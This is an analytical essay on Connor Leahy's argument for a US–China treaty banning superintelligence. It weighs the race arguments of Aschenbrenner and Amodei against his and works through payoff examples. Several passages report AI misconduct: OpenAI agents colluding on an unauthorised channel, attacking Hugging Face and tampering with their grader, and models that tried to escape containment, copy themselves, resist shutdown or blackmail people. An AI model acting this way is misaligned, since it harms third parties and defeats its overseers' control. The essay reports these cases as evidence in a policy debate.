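# Connor Leahy on the US–China AI race and international limits on superintelligence

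## What is the case for racing China, and who is Leahy to answer it?

Connor Leahy is a German-American AI researcher and campaigner who argues that no country should build superintelligence, and that the United States and China should agree by treaty not to. He co-founded EleutherAI, a collective that released open language models, and ran the AI safety company Conjecture until 2026. He is now US Director of ControlAI, a non-profit that lobbies legislators about the risk of human extinction from AI. American AI companies have made the opposing case in Washington, that the United States must reach superintelligence first because China will otherwise build it and dominate.

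Superintelligence means AI that outperforms all humans at all relevant cognitive tasks. No such system exists yet. Leahy uses a stricter definition. He told Canadian MPs on 1 December 2025 that such a system would also be "capable of acting beyond human oversight and control", according to the published *Evidence* (2025) of the House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics. People who want to win the race expect the system to have an owner, but accepting Leahy's definition means partly accepting that it would not. It therefore helps to ask whether AI will outperform all humans separately from whether its developers would then lose control of it.

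### The race argument

The argument has four premises:

1. Superintelligence is coming, probably within years.
2. It will give the first state to own it a decisive military and economic advantage.
3. China will build it if the West does not.
4. A Western lead is safer than a Chinese lead or a tie.

The conclusion is that the United States should stay ahead and build superintelligence first. This depends on a further premise, usually unstated, that whoever builds it will control it.

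Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the argument its strongest form in *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series. He expected superintelligence to supply billions of automated scientists and engineers, who would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compared the result to the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's beat the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 soldiers and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 soldiers and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thought a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as lopsided, and could even let the leading side find and destroy a rival's nuclear submarines and mobile missiles.

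The comparison is incomplete because the coalition in 1991 already had its weapons in the field, whereas a country with a lead in AI would still have to use that lead to build them. Aschenbrenner answered that robot factories would build them, and that in a fast enough takeoff, superhuman hacking and a modest number of drones might be enough before the factories were ready. Both are forecasts, and the claim of a decisive advantage depends on at least one of them being correct.

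Aschenbrenner warned against complacency about China. In 2024 he judged Chinese models to be, at best, as good as those of second-tier American laboratories, but he thought China could catch up by outbuilding the United States and stealing its algorithms. Chinese firms could make 7-nanometre chips, and he estimated that Huawei's best AI chip was only two to three times worse than Nvidia's equivalent in performance per dollar. China had added about as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States had in total. He thought security at American laboratories was so poor that Chinese spies could steal the key research ideas, or steal a finished model by taking its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

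The fourth premise combines a point about values with a point about time. A dictator with superintelligence could rule permanently, because robot police and soldiers would not mutiny and AI could watch every citizen for dissent. The point about time appeals to people who fear AI itself. Aschenbrenner expected an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI systems do AI research and improve very quickly, and he thought the risk of losing control would peak then. A country two years ahead could stop for six months during it, or divert much of its computing power to alignment research (the work of making AI systems do what their developers intend), without losing its lead. If it were only two months ahead, it would rush for fear that its rival was rushing.

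This argument for racing depends on the United States having a long lead, and it weakens as that lead shrinks. With a short lead it counts against racing, as Aschenbrenner acknowledged when he said that if the United States only just inched ahead, the victory would probably be pyrrhic.

Aschenbrenner also considered an international safety treaty and called it fanciful. He argued that governments that took AI seriously enough to fear it would also see that a few months' delay might leave them behind for good. Each would be tempted by breakout, a sudden dash to build what the treaty forbids before the others can respond. He contrasted this with the arms control of the 1980s, which left each superpower with thousands of warheads, so that a country gained little by secretly building a few more. A ban on superintelligence would leave every country with none, so a secret crash programme could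 give one of them a decisive advantage. He did want a deal with China eventually, once the United States had clearly won. The United States would offer China non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits in return for accepting American rules on proliferation.

### Amodei's version: slow down, but stay ahead

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave the argument its current form in September 2026. He had earlier called even a substantial slowdown untenable because authoritarian countries would carry on. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that AI companies must slow down, having changed his mind for two reasons. Since about the summer, AI had been advancing much faster because AI systems were helping to build their successors. A swarm of OpenAI's agents had also attacked the computers of another company, Hugging Face, without being asked, and had tried to break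 into the software that was grading them. Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet.

Amodei's plan has three steps. Companies would first give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where competition law prevents such agreements. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. He says explicitly that pacing does not mean halting.

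*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes and disputes Amodei's argument that China limits how much democracies can slow AI development. In his view, they can slow down only by as much as they lead, so if American companies were six months ahead, they could spend six months on safety and no more. A Chinese lead, Amodei writes, "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". He argues that Chinese projects would run risks of misalignment that American companies are carefully preventing, and that even if the projects escaped those risks, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

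Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but objects that Amodei leaves out the steps between a Chinese lead and Chinese domination. A country can lead in cyber offence while trailing in robotics, or top a benchmark in September and be overtaken in October. Drones need minerals, factories, energy and trained crews as well as AI. The objection is fair, and it also applies to Aschenbrenner's Gulf War analogy.

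Bauschard also says Amodei contradicts himself by describing AI as something that might escape human control when he writes about safety, but as an obedient tool of the state when he writes about China. That criticism seems too strong, because Amodei considers both the possibility that Chinese developers lose control of AI and the possibility that they keep it. Amodei's argument is weaker where he assumes that American companies are preventing the danger, since his own essay cites a serious failure at OpenAI and milder ones at Anthropic.

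Amodei thinks an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk, but if the American lead is shorter than that, his rule forbids democracies from taking the time unless China slows too. Eli Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, makes a similar argument in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. He believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, that the American lead is far shorter, and that an international agreement is therefore probably necessary. The same objection applies to Aschenbrenner's two-year cushion.

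Lifland was answering a second essay by Amodei, published on 30 November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei writes that authoritarian states must not build it first, that its benefits are great, and that it can be developed safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. So he and people like Leahy disagree partly about whether anyone can build such systems safely, which is a technical question that views about China can't settle.

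Lifland's own proposal falls between the two, since he allows that China might race but wants to try for a treaty first. He thinks the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. In his view, American companies should resume only if Beijing seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as they could without losing.

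### How companies took the argument to Washington

The race argument is also a lobbying position. In a May 2026 policy paper that sketches two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic argued that democracies must lead in developing and deploying AI. It credited their large advantage in computing power to Western innovation and American export controls on advanced chips. It judged Chinese laboratories to be "not far behind" in the intelligence of their models. The technology news site The Decoder, in *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*, summarized the choice as one between the United States securing its lead in computing power and authoritarian regimes setting the rules. In November, Amodei still wanted to keep the export controls, alongside talks with China on safety.

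Anthropic has a commercial stake in this. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that the company was winning the race that its chief executive proposed to slow. It was also preparing to sell shares to the public and advertising a potential market of $30 trillion. Two competitors, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX, responded favourably to the September plan. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but doubts that the industry should police itself. Anthropic's stake does not make the race argument false, but it is a reason for people who do not profit from the answer to check its premises.

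### Leahy's career and statements

Leahy came to the subject by building the technology. In July 2020 he founded EleutherAI with Sid Black and Leo Gao, at first to reproduce GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had kept closed. In June 2021 the group released GPT-J-6B, then the largest open model of its kind, which anyone in any country could download. Leahy has since told Canadian MPs that open release makes AI harder to control than nuclear material, which is bulky and needs visible industrial plants.

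In March 2022 Leahy co-founded Conjecture to work on alignment. A year later he signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter, which asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In March 2026 he announced that Conjecture was winding down and that he was joining ControlAI, which he had previously advised. This background gives him some standing on how AI systems work and how their developers behave, but no particular standing on Chinese politics or arms control, so his claims on those subjects need support from other sources.

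His case against the race, and the wider case for stopping that lies behind it, is spread over testimony, writing and interviews:

- Clearer Thinking's *Will AI destroy civilization in the near future?* (2023), a podcast interview from June of that year, is about extinction risk in general and whether people could switch off an AI that got out of hand.
- *The Compendium* (2024) is a long online statement in which Leahy, Alfour and colleagues collect their arguments about the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human breadth. It has five authors, so a sentence in it is not necessarily Leahy's own.
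- The Trajectory's *Slamming the Brakes on the AGI Arms Race* is a podcast episode from a series on governing AGI.
- The House of Commons hearing of 1 December 2025 put Leahy beside Gabriel Alfour, Conjecture's chief technology officer. When an MP asked what would happen if Russia or China stayed outside a treaty, it was Alfour who answered.
- On 15 April 2026 Leahy appeared without Alfour before the Standing Senate Committee on Transport and Communications, whose *Evidence* (2026) has his fullest remarks on enforcement.
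- On the Modern CTO Podcast, as a guest from ControlAI, he discussed banning superintelligence outright.

Leahy has sought stronger measures over time. The 2023 letter called on laboratories to pause temporarily. By December 2025 he wanted governments to prohibit superintelligence by international agreement, and in April 2026 he spoke of sanctions and, if necessary, self-defence against those who build it anyway.

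He also accepts part of the race argument. He told the senators that he does not campaign to slow the building of data centres, because that would shift power away from the West. If Western countries gave up AI entirely, he said, the companies would "defect to China and/or rogue nations" and carry on there. He therefore proposes a mutual halt, in which the United States, China and others all refrain from building superintelligence while keeping more ordinary AI.

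### Leahy's answer in three claims

Leahy's first claim is that nobody wins the race. "It doesn't matter who does it; there will be no benefits," he told the House of Commons committee. He is disputing the unstated premise that whoever builds superintelligence will stay in control of it. If he is right, the decisive advantage would belong to the machine, and a Western lead would only determine which country loses control first.

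Leahy next argues that China could agree to limits on superintelligence. He points out that in 1987, during the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union signed both a major nuclear treaty and the Montreal Protocol, which phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. He says the two governments acted out of self-interest, and that China's government could do the same.

Finally, a treaty could work. Leahy wants a "trust-but-verify" regime, in which each country bans superintelligence at home and all of them act against any that cheats. He describes the task as tractable but hard. How well the treaty withstands Aschenbrenner's objection about breakout depends heavily on whether anyone can win the race. Every government that signed would have a strong reason to cheat if the first owner of superintelligence could control it. If no owner could, a government that understood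 this would gain nothing by cheating, and the treaty would mainly have to catch governments that did not believe it.

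## Why does Leahy say that nobody can win a race to superintelligence?

In December 2025, the Canadian MP Linda Lapointe asked Leahy about regulating AI worldwide. He replied, "There is no winning, ultimately, if superintelligence is built," according to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #20 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics* (2025). His reasons start from how engineers make AI, and they would apply whichever countries were competing.

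### From training to loss of control

Programmers write ordinary software line by line, so somebody chose each thing it does. Developers of modern AI instead use enormous computing power to train a neural network on vast amounts of data. Leahy describes the network as billions of numbers that give you ChatGPT if a computer multiplies and adds them in the right order. He says that developers grow such systems and do not know what is going on inside the numbers. He often quotes Amodei's estimate that people understand perhaps 3% of how the systems work, which he thinks is too high.

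Developers who do not understand a system cannot reliably predict or correct it. Alfour told the same hearing that when an AI system encourages a young person to commit suicide, or resists being shut down, no engineer programmed it to do so or knows how to prevent it from happening again. Leahy told the Standing Senate Committee on Transport and Communications in April 2026 that some AI systems had tried during testing to escape containment, copy themselves to other servers, or blackmail people who threatened to delete them.

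Leahy told the senators that scientists do not yet know what it would mean to control AI systems smarter than people. He compared this with nuclear power, where a reactor's designers must write a detailed safety case and a regulator must check it before anyone builds. Nobody knows how to write such a case for superintelligence. One senator asked whether AI could police other AI, and Leahy answered that no existing effort had adequate funding or scope. Another mentioned the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's idea of giving AI a maternal instinct. Leahy admires Hinton but did not think this feasible soon, because people understand human emotions even less than they understand AI.

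Leahy expects superintelligence to take the form of millions or billions of systems, rather than a single machine with a master plan, because software is easy to copy. These systems would have many different tasks and would compete with each other for resources and for political and military power. He says he does not know what goals they would have. He thinks they would outcompete people in science, business, persuasion and war, and would probably drive humanity to extinction by taking the resources it needs. He also thinks people could not count on deleting a superintelligence, since it would be a computer file that spreads, and its makers might not recognise what they had built until too late. If all this is right, neither the United States nor China could control a superintelligence it built.

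The weakest step in Leahy's argument is the inference that people can't control a system they don't understand. In Modern CTO's *Confronting Plummeting Birth Rates & Banning Superintelligence with Connor Leahy*, the host, Joel Beasley, happened to mention a counterexample, which is that anaesthetists can switch consciousness off and on again although nobody knows exactly what it is. But anaesthetists learned through practice on patients who were not trying to outwit them, and each mistake harmed only one patient. Leahy's argument also requires that the first serious mistake with superintelligence would leave no chance to try again, or that nobody would notice it in time to learn from it. That is plausible for a system smarter than its supervisors, but he mostly asserts it rather than showing it.

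On the podcast, Leahy said he was open to the idea that three generations of the greatest mathematicians, scientists and philosophers might work out how to make superintelligence safe. So "There is no winning" is best read as a claim about superintelligence built with roughly today's knowledge, in the few years a race would allow.

### The race before superintelligence

At the December hearing, Alfour distinguished between the periods before and after superintelligence is built, which Leahy's short answer does not do. Michael Barrett, the MP who raised the possibility of Russia or China staying outside a treaty, had also asked whether Canada could use AI models to defend itself against theirs. Alfour replied that once anyone builds superintelligence, everyone loses, because only the AI systems have any agency left, according to openparliament.ca. Before that point, he said, "there is an actual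 race", since a country that can still steer its systems gains a lot from having stronger ones. He did not say whether AI could serve as a defence.

On this view, people who want to race are right about every system short of superintelligence, including those that improve a country's weapons, hacking and industry. But nobody knows where the boundary lies, which Leahy compares to driving in thick fog towards a cliff. Each advance is worth having until the one that reaches superintelligence, so a government could accept that nobody can win the race and still have reason to continue.

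For this reason both men want limits on precursors, the things needed to build superintelligence, as well as on the finished system. Alfour sorts precursors by their other uses. AI that advances AI research without human oversight has few. Data centres are valuable to the economy and hacking tools to the military, so he wants international agreements on those, so that no country puts itself at a disadvantage by limiting them alone.

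Leahy follows the same logic when he refuses to campaign against data centres for fear of shifting power away from the West. Aschenbrenner or Amodei could have given the same reason. Leahy disagrees with them about what happens at the end of the race. He told the senators that the AI companies are "delusionally optimistic" about their ability to keep control of their systems, and that without regulation the most reckless of them will move fastest.

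Leahy did not address a risk in this position. Data centres that keep the West ahead also bring superintelligence closer, and Alfour says that superintelligence gets easier to build over time. If no agreement is reached, continuing to build data centres will have helped to produce the superintelligence that Leahy wants to ban.

### A worked example

Some invented numbers help to show what follows if Leahy is right, or partly right, about control. Suppose that two rival countries can each race or halt, and that each values the outcomes like this:

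- 100 for winning the race and controlling the superintelligence
- 50 for a mutual halt
- 10 if the rival wins and controls it
- 0 if whoever builds it loses control

Suppose for now that the chance of losing control is p, whichever country builds superintelligence. If both countries race with equal odds, each has a 50% chance of winning, worth 100, and a 50% chance of losing, worth 10, for an average of 55. They get this only if the winner keeps control, so racing is worth 55(1−p) to each. A mutual halt is worth 50, which is more than racing if p exceeds 1/11, or about 9%.

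A country that broke the halt while its rival kept to it would be sure to win the race. Its expected payoff would be 100(1−p), which is more than 50 when p is below 50%. A country that halted while its rival raced would have an expected payoff of only 10(1−p).

| What the two countries do | p = 5% | p = 30% | p = 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both race | 52.25 | 38.5 | 22 |
| Both halt | 50 | 50 | 50 |
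| This country races, its rival halts | 95 | 70 | 40 |
| This country halts, its rival races | 9.5 | 7 | 4 |

At 30%, both countries would be better off with a mutual halt than with a race, but each does better by racing, whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma. At 60%, each country prefers to halt if it is sure its rival will, and races only if it expects the rival to race. This is a trust dilemma, which is much easier to escape because neither country wants to break a halt that the other is keeping.

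In this example, halting alone is never better than racing. At the hearing, the MP Gabriel Hardy worried that Canada would fall behind if it slowed down, and Alfour answered that stopping the development of superintelligence "does not hurt Canada", because no country can control it. With these numbers, Alfour's claim that stopping does no harm is true only if loss of control is certain, because racing and halting alone are then both worth nothing. Even then, Canada would gain from halting only if everyone else halted too. The no-winner premise therefore supports only a mutual halt.

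A unilateral halt could be the better choice if racing itself made loss of control more likely, but the effect would have to be very large. Suppose a country racing alone had a 50% chance of keeping control. Its rival could then expect a payoff of 5 from halting, and would do worse by joining the race only if joining cut the chance of control to below about 9%.

The results also depend on how much a mutual halt is worth compared with victory. Leahy would presumably value it at well above half as much as victory, since he wants to keep today's AI and go on to more powerful applications. If a mutual halt were worth 90, cheating would be the better choice only if p were below 10%. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and someone who thought only superintelligence could deliver such benefits might value a mutual halt at 20. Cheating would then be the better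 choice if p were below 80%. People who agree about the danger can therefore disagree about racing if they disagree about how much the world would miss by not building superintelligence.

### Do the race's own assumptions defeat it?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that racing is a mistake, and they do so without estimating the chance of losing control. They start from the race argument's premise that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage. They also assume, as the race argument must, that governments know about this advantage, act rationally, and care above all about surviving. If these assumptions hold, they say, a race is extremely dangerous.

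The race is dangerous even before anyone finishes it. If an American project threatened to cancel out China's nuclear deterrent, China would have a reason to attack the data centres first. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways to avoid a serious risk of war and find problems with each. China might not realise what was at stake, but then the United States would have nobody to race. The United States might hide its progress, but a project that large is hard to hide. Or China might decide not to attack because it expected to win, but that implies a race so close that neither side could spare time for safety.

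If the project survived to completion, its owner would have an AI able to defeat a great power's armed forces, and losing control of it would threaten the owner as much as anyone. Bauschard likewise asks why the United States should expect to control an AI powerful enough to make industry, energy and alliances irrelevant. Katzke and Futerman add that a decisive advantage probably requires AI to improve too fast for rivals to catch up. Methods of control that worked on weaker systems might then fail, with little time to invent new ones.

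The last danger they describe applies even if people can control a superintelligence. The few in charge of it would have a decisive advantage over everyone else in their own country, which would make a coup far more likely to succeed. Leahy's argument that nobody can win does not cover this case, because he expects nobody to be in control of a superintelligence.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that governments face a trust dilemma if the chance of any of these disasters is more than negligible. In the worked example, the chance had to exceed 50%. Their threshold is lower partly because they assume that governments want security rather than dominance. If winning is worth no more than a mutual halt, even a small risk of disaster makes it foolish to break the halt. They also count more kinds of disaster. If war, loss of control and domestic tyranny were equally bad and independent, a chance of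 about 21% for each would bring the chance of at least one above 50%.

One of Katzke and Futerman's own examples shows how easily restraint could fail. Suppose the US government sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not, and regards both outcomes as equally disastrous. It will build superintelligence unless something brings the chance of China building it below 10%. Katzke and Futerman make a good case that racing is dangerous on the racers' own terms, but a frightened government might still think that holding back was worse.

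### Could a careful leader do better?

The argument so far assumes that p is the same for everyone. The main reply is that a careful developer with time to spare would have a lower p than a careless one in a hurry. Amodei makes this reply, though not to Leahy by name, in his November 2026 essay, where he rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster. In his view, whether developers lose control depends on how carefully they train a model, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He also expects carefully built AI to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly.

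Amodei had said in September that extra time would now be useful because current models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, and researchers can study those faults directly. He thought the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of powerful AI, and he compared studying them to learning human psychology from bacteria.

If Amodei is right, it matters who builds superintelligence. Suppose p is 5% for a careful country and 40% for its rival, with the other numbers from the example unchanged. If the careful country were certain to win, it could expect 95 from racing, compared with 50 from a mutual halt. With only even odds of winning, it could expect 50.5, barely more than from a halt, so even a careful country has little reason to race unless it has a secure lead.

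A lead in AI is hard to protect from theft. Harjas (2026) points out in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* that a cybersecurity start-up called Hacktron broke into OpenAI in July by taking over two employees' accounts. A state could presumably mount a stronger attack. If it stole an AI able to do research at a superhuman level, the American lead would disappear just when companies had planned to use it to work on safety.

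Even a secure lead would eventually end. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, asks what the winner would do with the year or two before its rivals caught up. It could sabotage their projects, bomb them, share the technology, or enjoy the economic growth and wait. If it waited, the careless rival would still build its own system, and on the figures above, the chance that both countries kept control would be only 57%. To cover the remaining risk, the winner would have to rely on Amodei's hope that good AI could defend against bad AI.

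It is also unclear whether careful developers can get p as low as 5%. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Amodei lists precautions that would reduce the risk, but listing them does not show that they would be enough for superintelligence. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, is less confident than Amodei, his chief executive. In a post that Smith (2026) reproduces in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

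Hubinger's figure only approximates p, because it covers AI from every developer and allows that nobody may build superintelligence in that time. As a rough guide, it is just above the 9% at which a mutual halt becomes better than an equal race in the worked example, and far below the 50% at which cheating stops being tempting.

Leahy's closest answer to the argument that a careful leader could use its lead to slow down is his image of a driver near a cliff in fog. He told Modern CTO that the driver can either stop or crawl so carefully that the car could never go over. Amodei's plan to slow down is a kind of crawling, so the two men disagree more about speed than about principle. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, whereas Leahy talks of generations. No plausible lead over China would be that long, so Leahy's version of caution requires China to stop too.

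### What the failures of 2026 show about control

The attack on Hugging Face, which helped to change Amodei's mind about slowing down, is the best-documented recent failure of control. It happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was evaluating its agents' skill at hacking. METR, an independent AI evaluator, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI was scoring the evaluation. Amodei adds that some sacrificed themselves for the success of the group.

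This is strong evidence for the early steps of Leahy's argument, because the agents acted without being asked and OpenAI's attempt to keep them apart had failed. It also counts against the careful-leader reply, since the failure happened at one of the American companies whose lead is supposed to make the world safer. It is weaker evidence about superintelligence. The damage was small, and human investigators could work out afterwards much of what the agents had done and why, whereas Leahy fears systems that would leave nobody able to investigate.

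METR's review of Anthropic's risk report, published in October, bears more directly on whether careful developers know how to keep control. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe by acting against its wishes. METR's best guess was that this was true, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. It also saw examples withheld from the public version that made it think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

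If the risk is low because models have limited ability, it will rise as they improve unless something else keeps it low. Amodei thinks better alignment methods can do that if developers have time to find them. METR's review does not rule this out, since it assessed the models and methods of mid-2026, and other methods might work even if those fail. But given the review's findings, a government deciding whether to race could not yet cite Anthropic, which presents itself as the careful company, as proof that p is small.

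## Would China agree to limits?

Leahy thinks China could agree to a mutual halt for selfish reasons, just as the Soviet Union signed treaties with the United States for selfish reasons during the Cold War. In his 2026 interview with Modern CTO, he said that under a ban the United States would "make sure China is not doing it", and China would check on the United States in the same way. He did not explain in the interview why Beijing would agree, and he cited no statements by Chinese officials.

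Leahy said that more than 90% of the legislators, staff and others he talks to in Washington had never heard of superintelligence, or had perhaps heard the word once. He said over 80% are alarmed after a single half-hour meeting, and that Republicans and Democrats respond about equally. If officials mainly need someone to explain the danger, Chinese officials might be persuaded too. But these figures are a lobbyist's impressions of his own meetings, and officials who are alarmed are still far from signing a treaty.

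Leahy believes that China's leaders fear losing control of AI, that this fear would lead them to sign limits, and that they would comply with those limits. The evidence from 2026 that they fear losing control is fairly good, but the evidence that they would sign is poor. There is almost no evidence on whether they would comply, because China has not yet signed any limits.

### What Chinese leaders fear

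On 16 November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI might form aims that people neither expected nor wanted, and that humanity might not survive. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thinks no Chinese outlet this authoritative has described the existential risk more strongly. Leahy gives legislators a very similar warning.

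jacquesthibs adds some cautions. Some readers may take the article as the journal's own view and not a change of policy, and some Chinese readers understand the key phrase as a looser "intelligence burst". More importantly, the article does not call for slowing down. An official could accept every word of it and conclude that China needs better safeguards, or more chips.

The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that Xi Jinping urged AI safeguards at the White House on 24 September, while Donald Trump resisted curbs. When the two met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi wanted their countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control", according to the official English account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

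That phrase could cover several worries. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, gave a better idea of priorities in an essay published in mid-September. According to *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China* (Thorbecke, 2026), Chen's top concern was that people could use AI to disrupt social stability through deepfakes, influence operations and "cognitive warfare". Cyber threats to sensitive and personal data came second, and human extinction did not appear. The cyber threat was topical because a Californian security company had shown earlier that month how it could simulate a major breach of WeChat, the app on which much of Chinese daily life depends. WeChat's owner, Tencent, has since dealt with the weakness.

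Chen was mostly worried about people misusing AI, whereas Leahy is worried about what AI does by itself. A government can respond to deepfakes and data theft with censorship and better security at home. It needs other countries' help only with the danger Leahy describes, because a superintelligence that escaped in California would also threaten China.

Some people in Chinese industry think the danger is still some way off for them. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) quotes Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, who wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the "type of risk" that American companies were debating, and said that Chinese model makers "may need to speed up their pace". Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, that Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast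 followers. He said they expect American laboratories to do the hard work on alignment and security, and hope to piggyback on it.

This position is safe only if the Americans develop safeguards that work. METR's doubts about Anthropic's safeguards suggest that Chinese companies may not have much to copy, and a follower that copied the abilities faster than the safeguards would be in more danger than the leader. Still, if the Chinese government hears this view from its own industry, it has less reason to treat loss of control as its problem.

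China seems to be making some preparations, as the title of the Otago Daily Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) indicates. China took the most concrete step on the public record jointly with the United States.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

During Xi's state visit to Washington in September, the two governments agreed to open a communication channel for AI-related incidents. They also agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

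*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House calls these talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The name is misleading because, by the White House's account, the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The talks are therefore about AI in general, not the kind of system that Leahy wants to ban.

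Trump had ruled out anything stronger beforehand. On 24 September he said superintelligence would be a big topic, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is", and added that this was China's position too. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) quotes the remark from Bloomberg, which took it to mean that he expected no new guardrails, though out of context it could be read as a call to freeze the technology.

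Trump sounded different by November. jacquesthibs reports that the day after the Shenzhen meeting, Trump said he and Xi "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails". Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the two had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions made with AI, and he counted this among the trip's major achievements (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

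The Chinese accounts do not confirm either statement. The English account's only sentence on AI is the one about human control. The longer Chinese report by 杨 and 王 (2026), *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* ("Xi Jinping meets US President Trump"), has the same sentence, and neither account mentions guardrails or military decisions. In the Chinese report, Trump also proposes closer cooperation on "superintelligence", listed after farm products and energy, which sounds more like trade than arms control. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, pointed out that nine days after the meeting, neither government had explained how the military understanding would work.

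Even if Trump and Bessent described the meeting accurately, it produced no limit of the kind Leahy wants. A rule that humans must take part in military decisions restricts how armies use AI, and both countries could keep it while building superintelligence. An incident channel helps governments respond after something has gone wrong, which Leahy thinks would be too late with superintelligence. The meetings do show that the two governments can discuss AI safety at the highest level while still quarrelling over AI chips and export controls, disputes that *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists as unresolved.

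Events in September also weaken the claim that China would refuse limits. Xi publicly urged safeguards and Trump resisted them, so Beijing had no American offer of a halt to turn down. In the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin, a technology executive, calls the belief that China won't slow down if the United States does "complete BS". He may be right, but the lack of a real offer also counts against his confidence, because nobody knows how Beijing would respond to a serious proposal.

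### Would a deal keep China in second place?

Thorbecke writes that Beijing saw the September calls for a slowdown as an attempt to hold China back and dismissed some of the warnings as "fearmongering." The suspicion is reasonable in the case of the best-known call, Amodei's, because China is supposed to stay behind under his plan. He would slow democracies only by as much as they lead, and he wants to keep the export controls that limit China's supply of advanced chips.

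The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue in Salib (2026), *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, that China will not accept a deal on the pace of AI that leaves it permanently second. They want a mutual deal instead, and think the United States must be prepared to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage one.

The threat is meant to make refusing less attractive. In the earlier example, with a 30% chance of losing control, a country that broke a halt could expect a payoff of 70 instead of 50, so a penalty of more than 20 would remove the incentive to break it. Leahy would reserve sanctions for countries that build superintelligence anyway, while Salib and Goldstein would apply pressure earlier, to bring China to an agreement.

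Pressure that early is risky. China could retaliate, for instance by restricting the rare earths that American industry needs, so the United States would have to be willing to suffer for a treaty. The threat might also convince Beijing that AI safety was always a pretext for holding China back. Pressure would probably work better alongside an offer China had some reason to like.

Leahy's proposal could be such an offer. Salib and Goldstein object to deals that preserve an American lead, but a ban on superintelligence would apply equally to both countries. It might even suit the country that is behind, because the leader would have to stop at the limit while the other caught up. Amodei's plan has no such limit, so China could remain behind for as long as the plan lasted.

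The treaty's limits on precursors would determine whether it was equal in practice. China is well behind the United States in computing power and data centres, as Thompson notes, so capping each country's data centres at their present size would make the American advantage permanent. Export controls would have a similar effect if they stayed in force under the ban. Leahy leaves data centres alone to avoid weakening the West, so Chinese negotiators could fairly ask whether he also wanted the treaty to preserve Western power.

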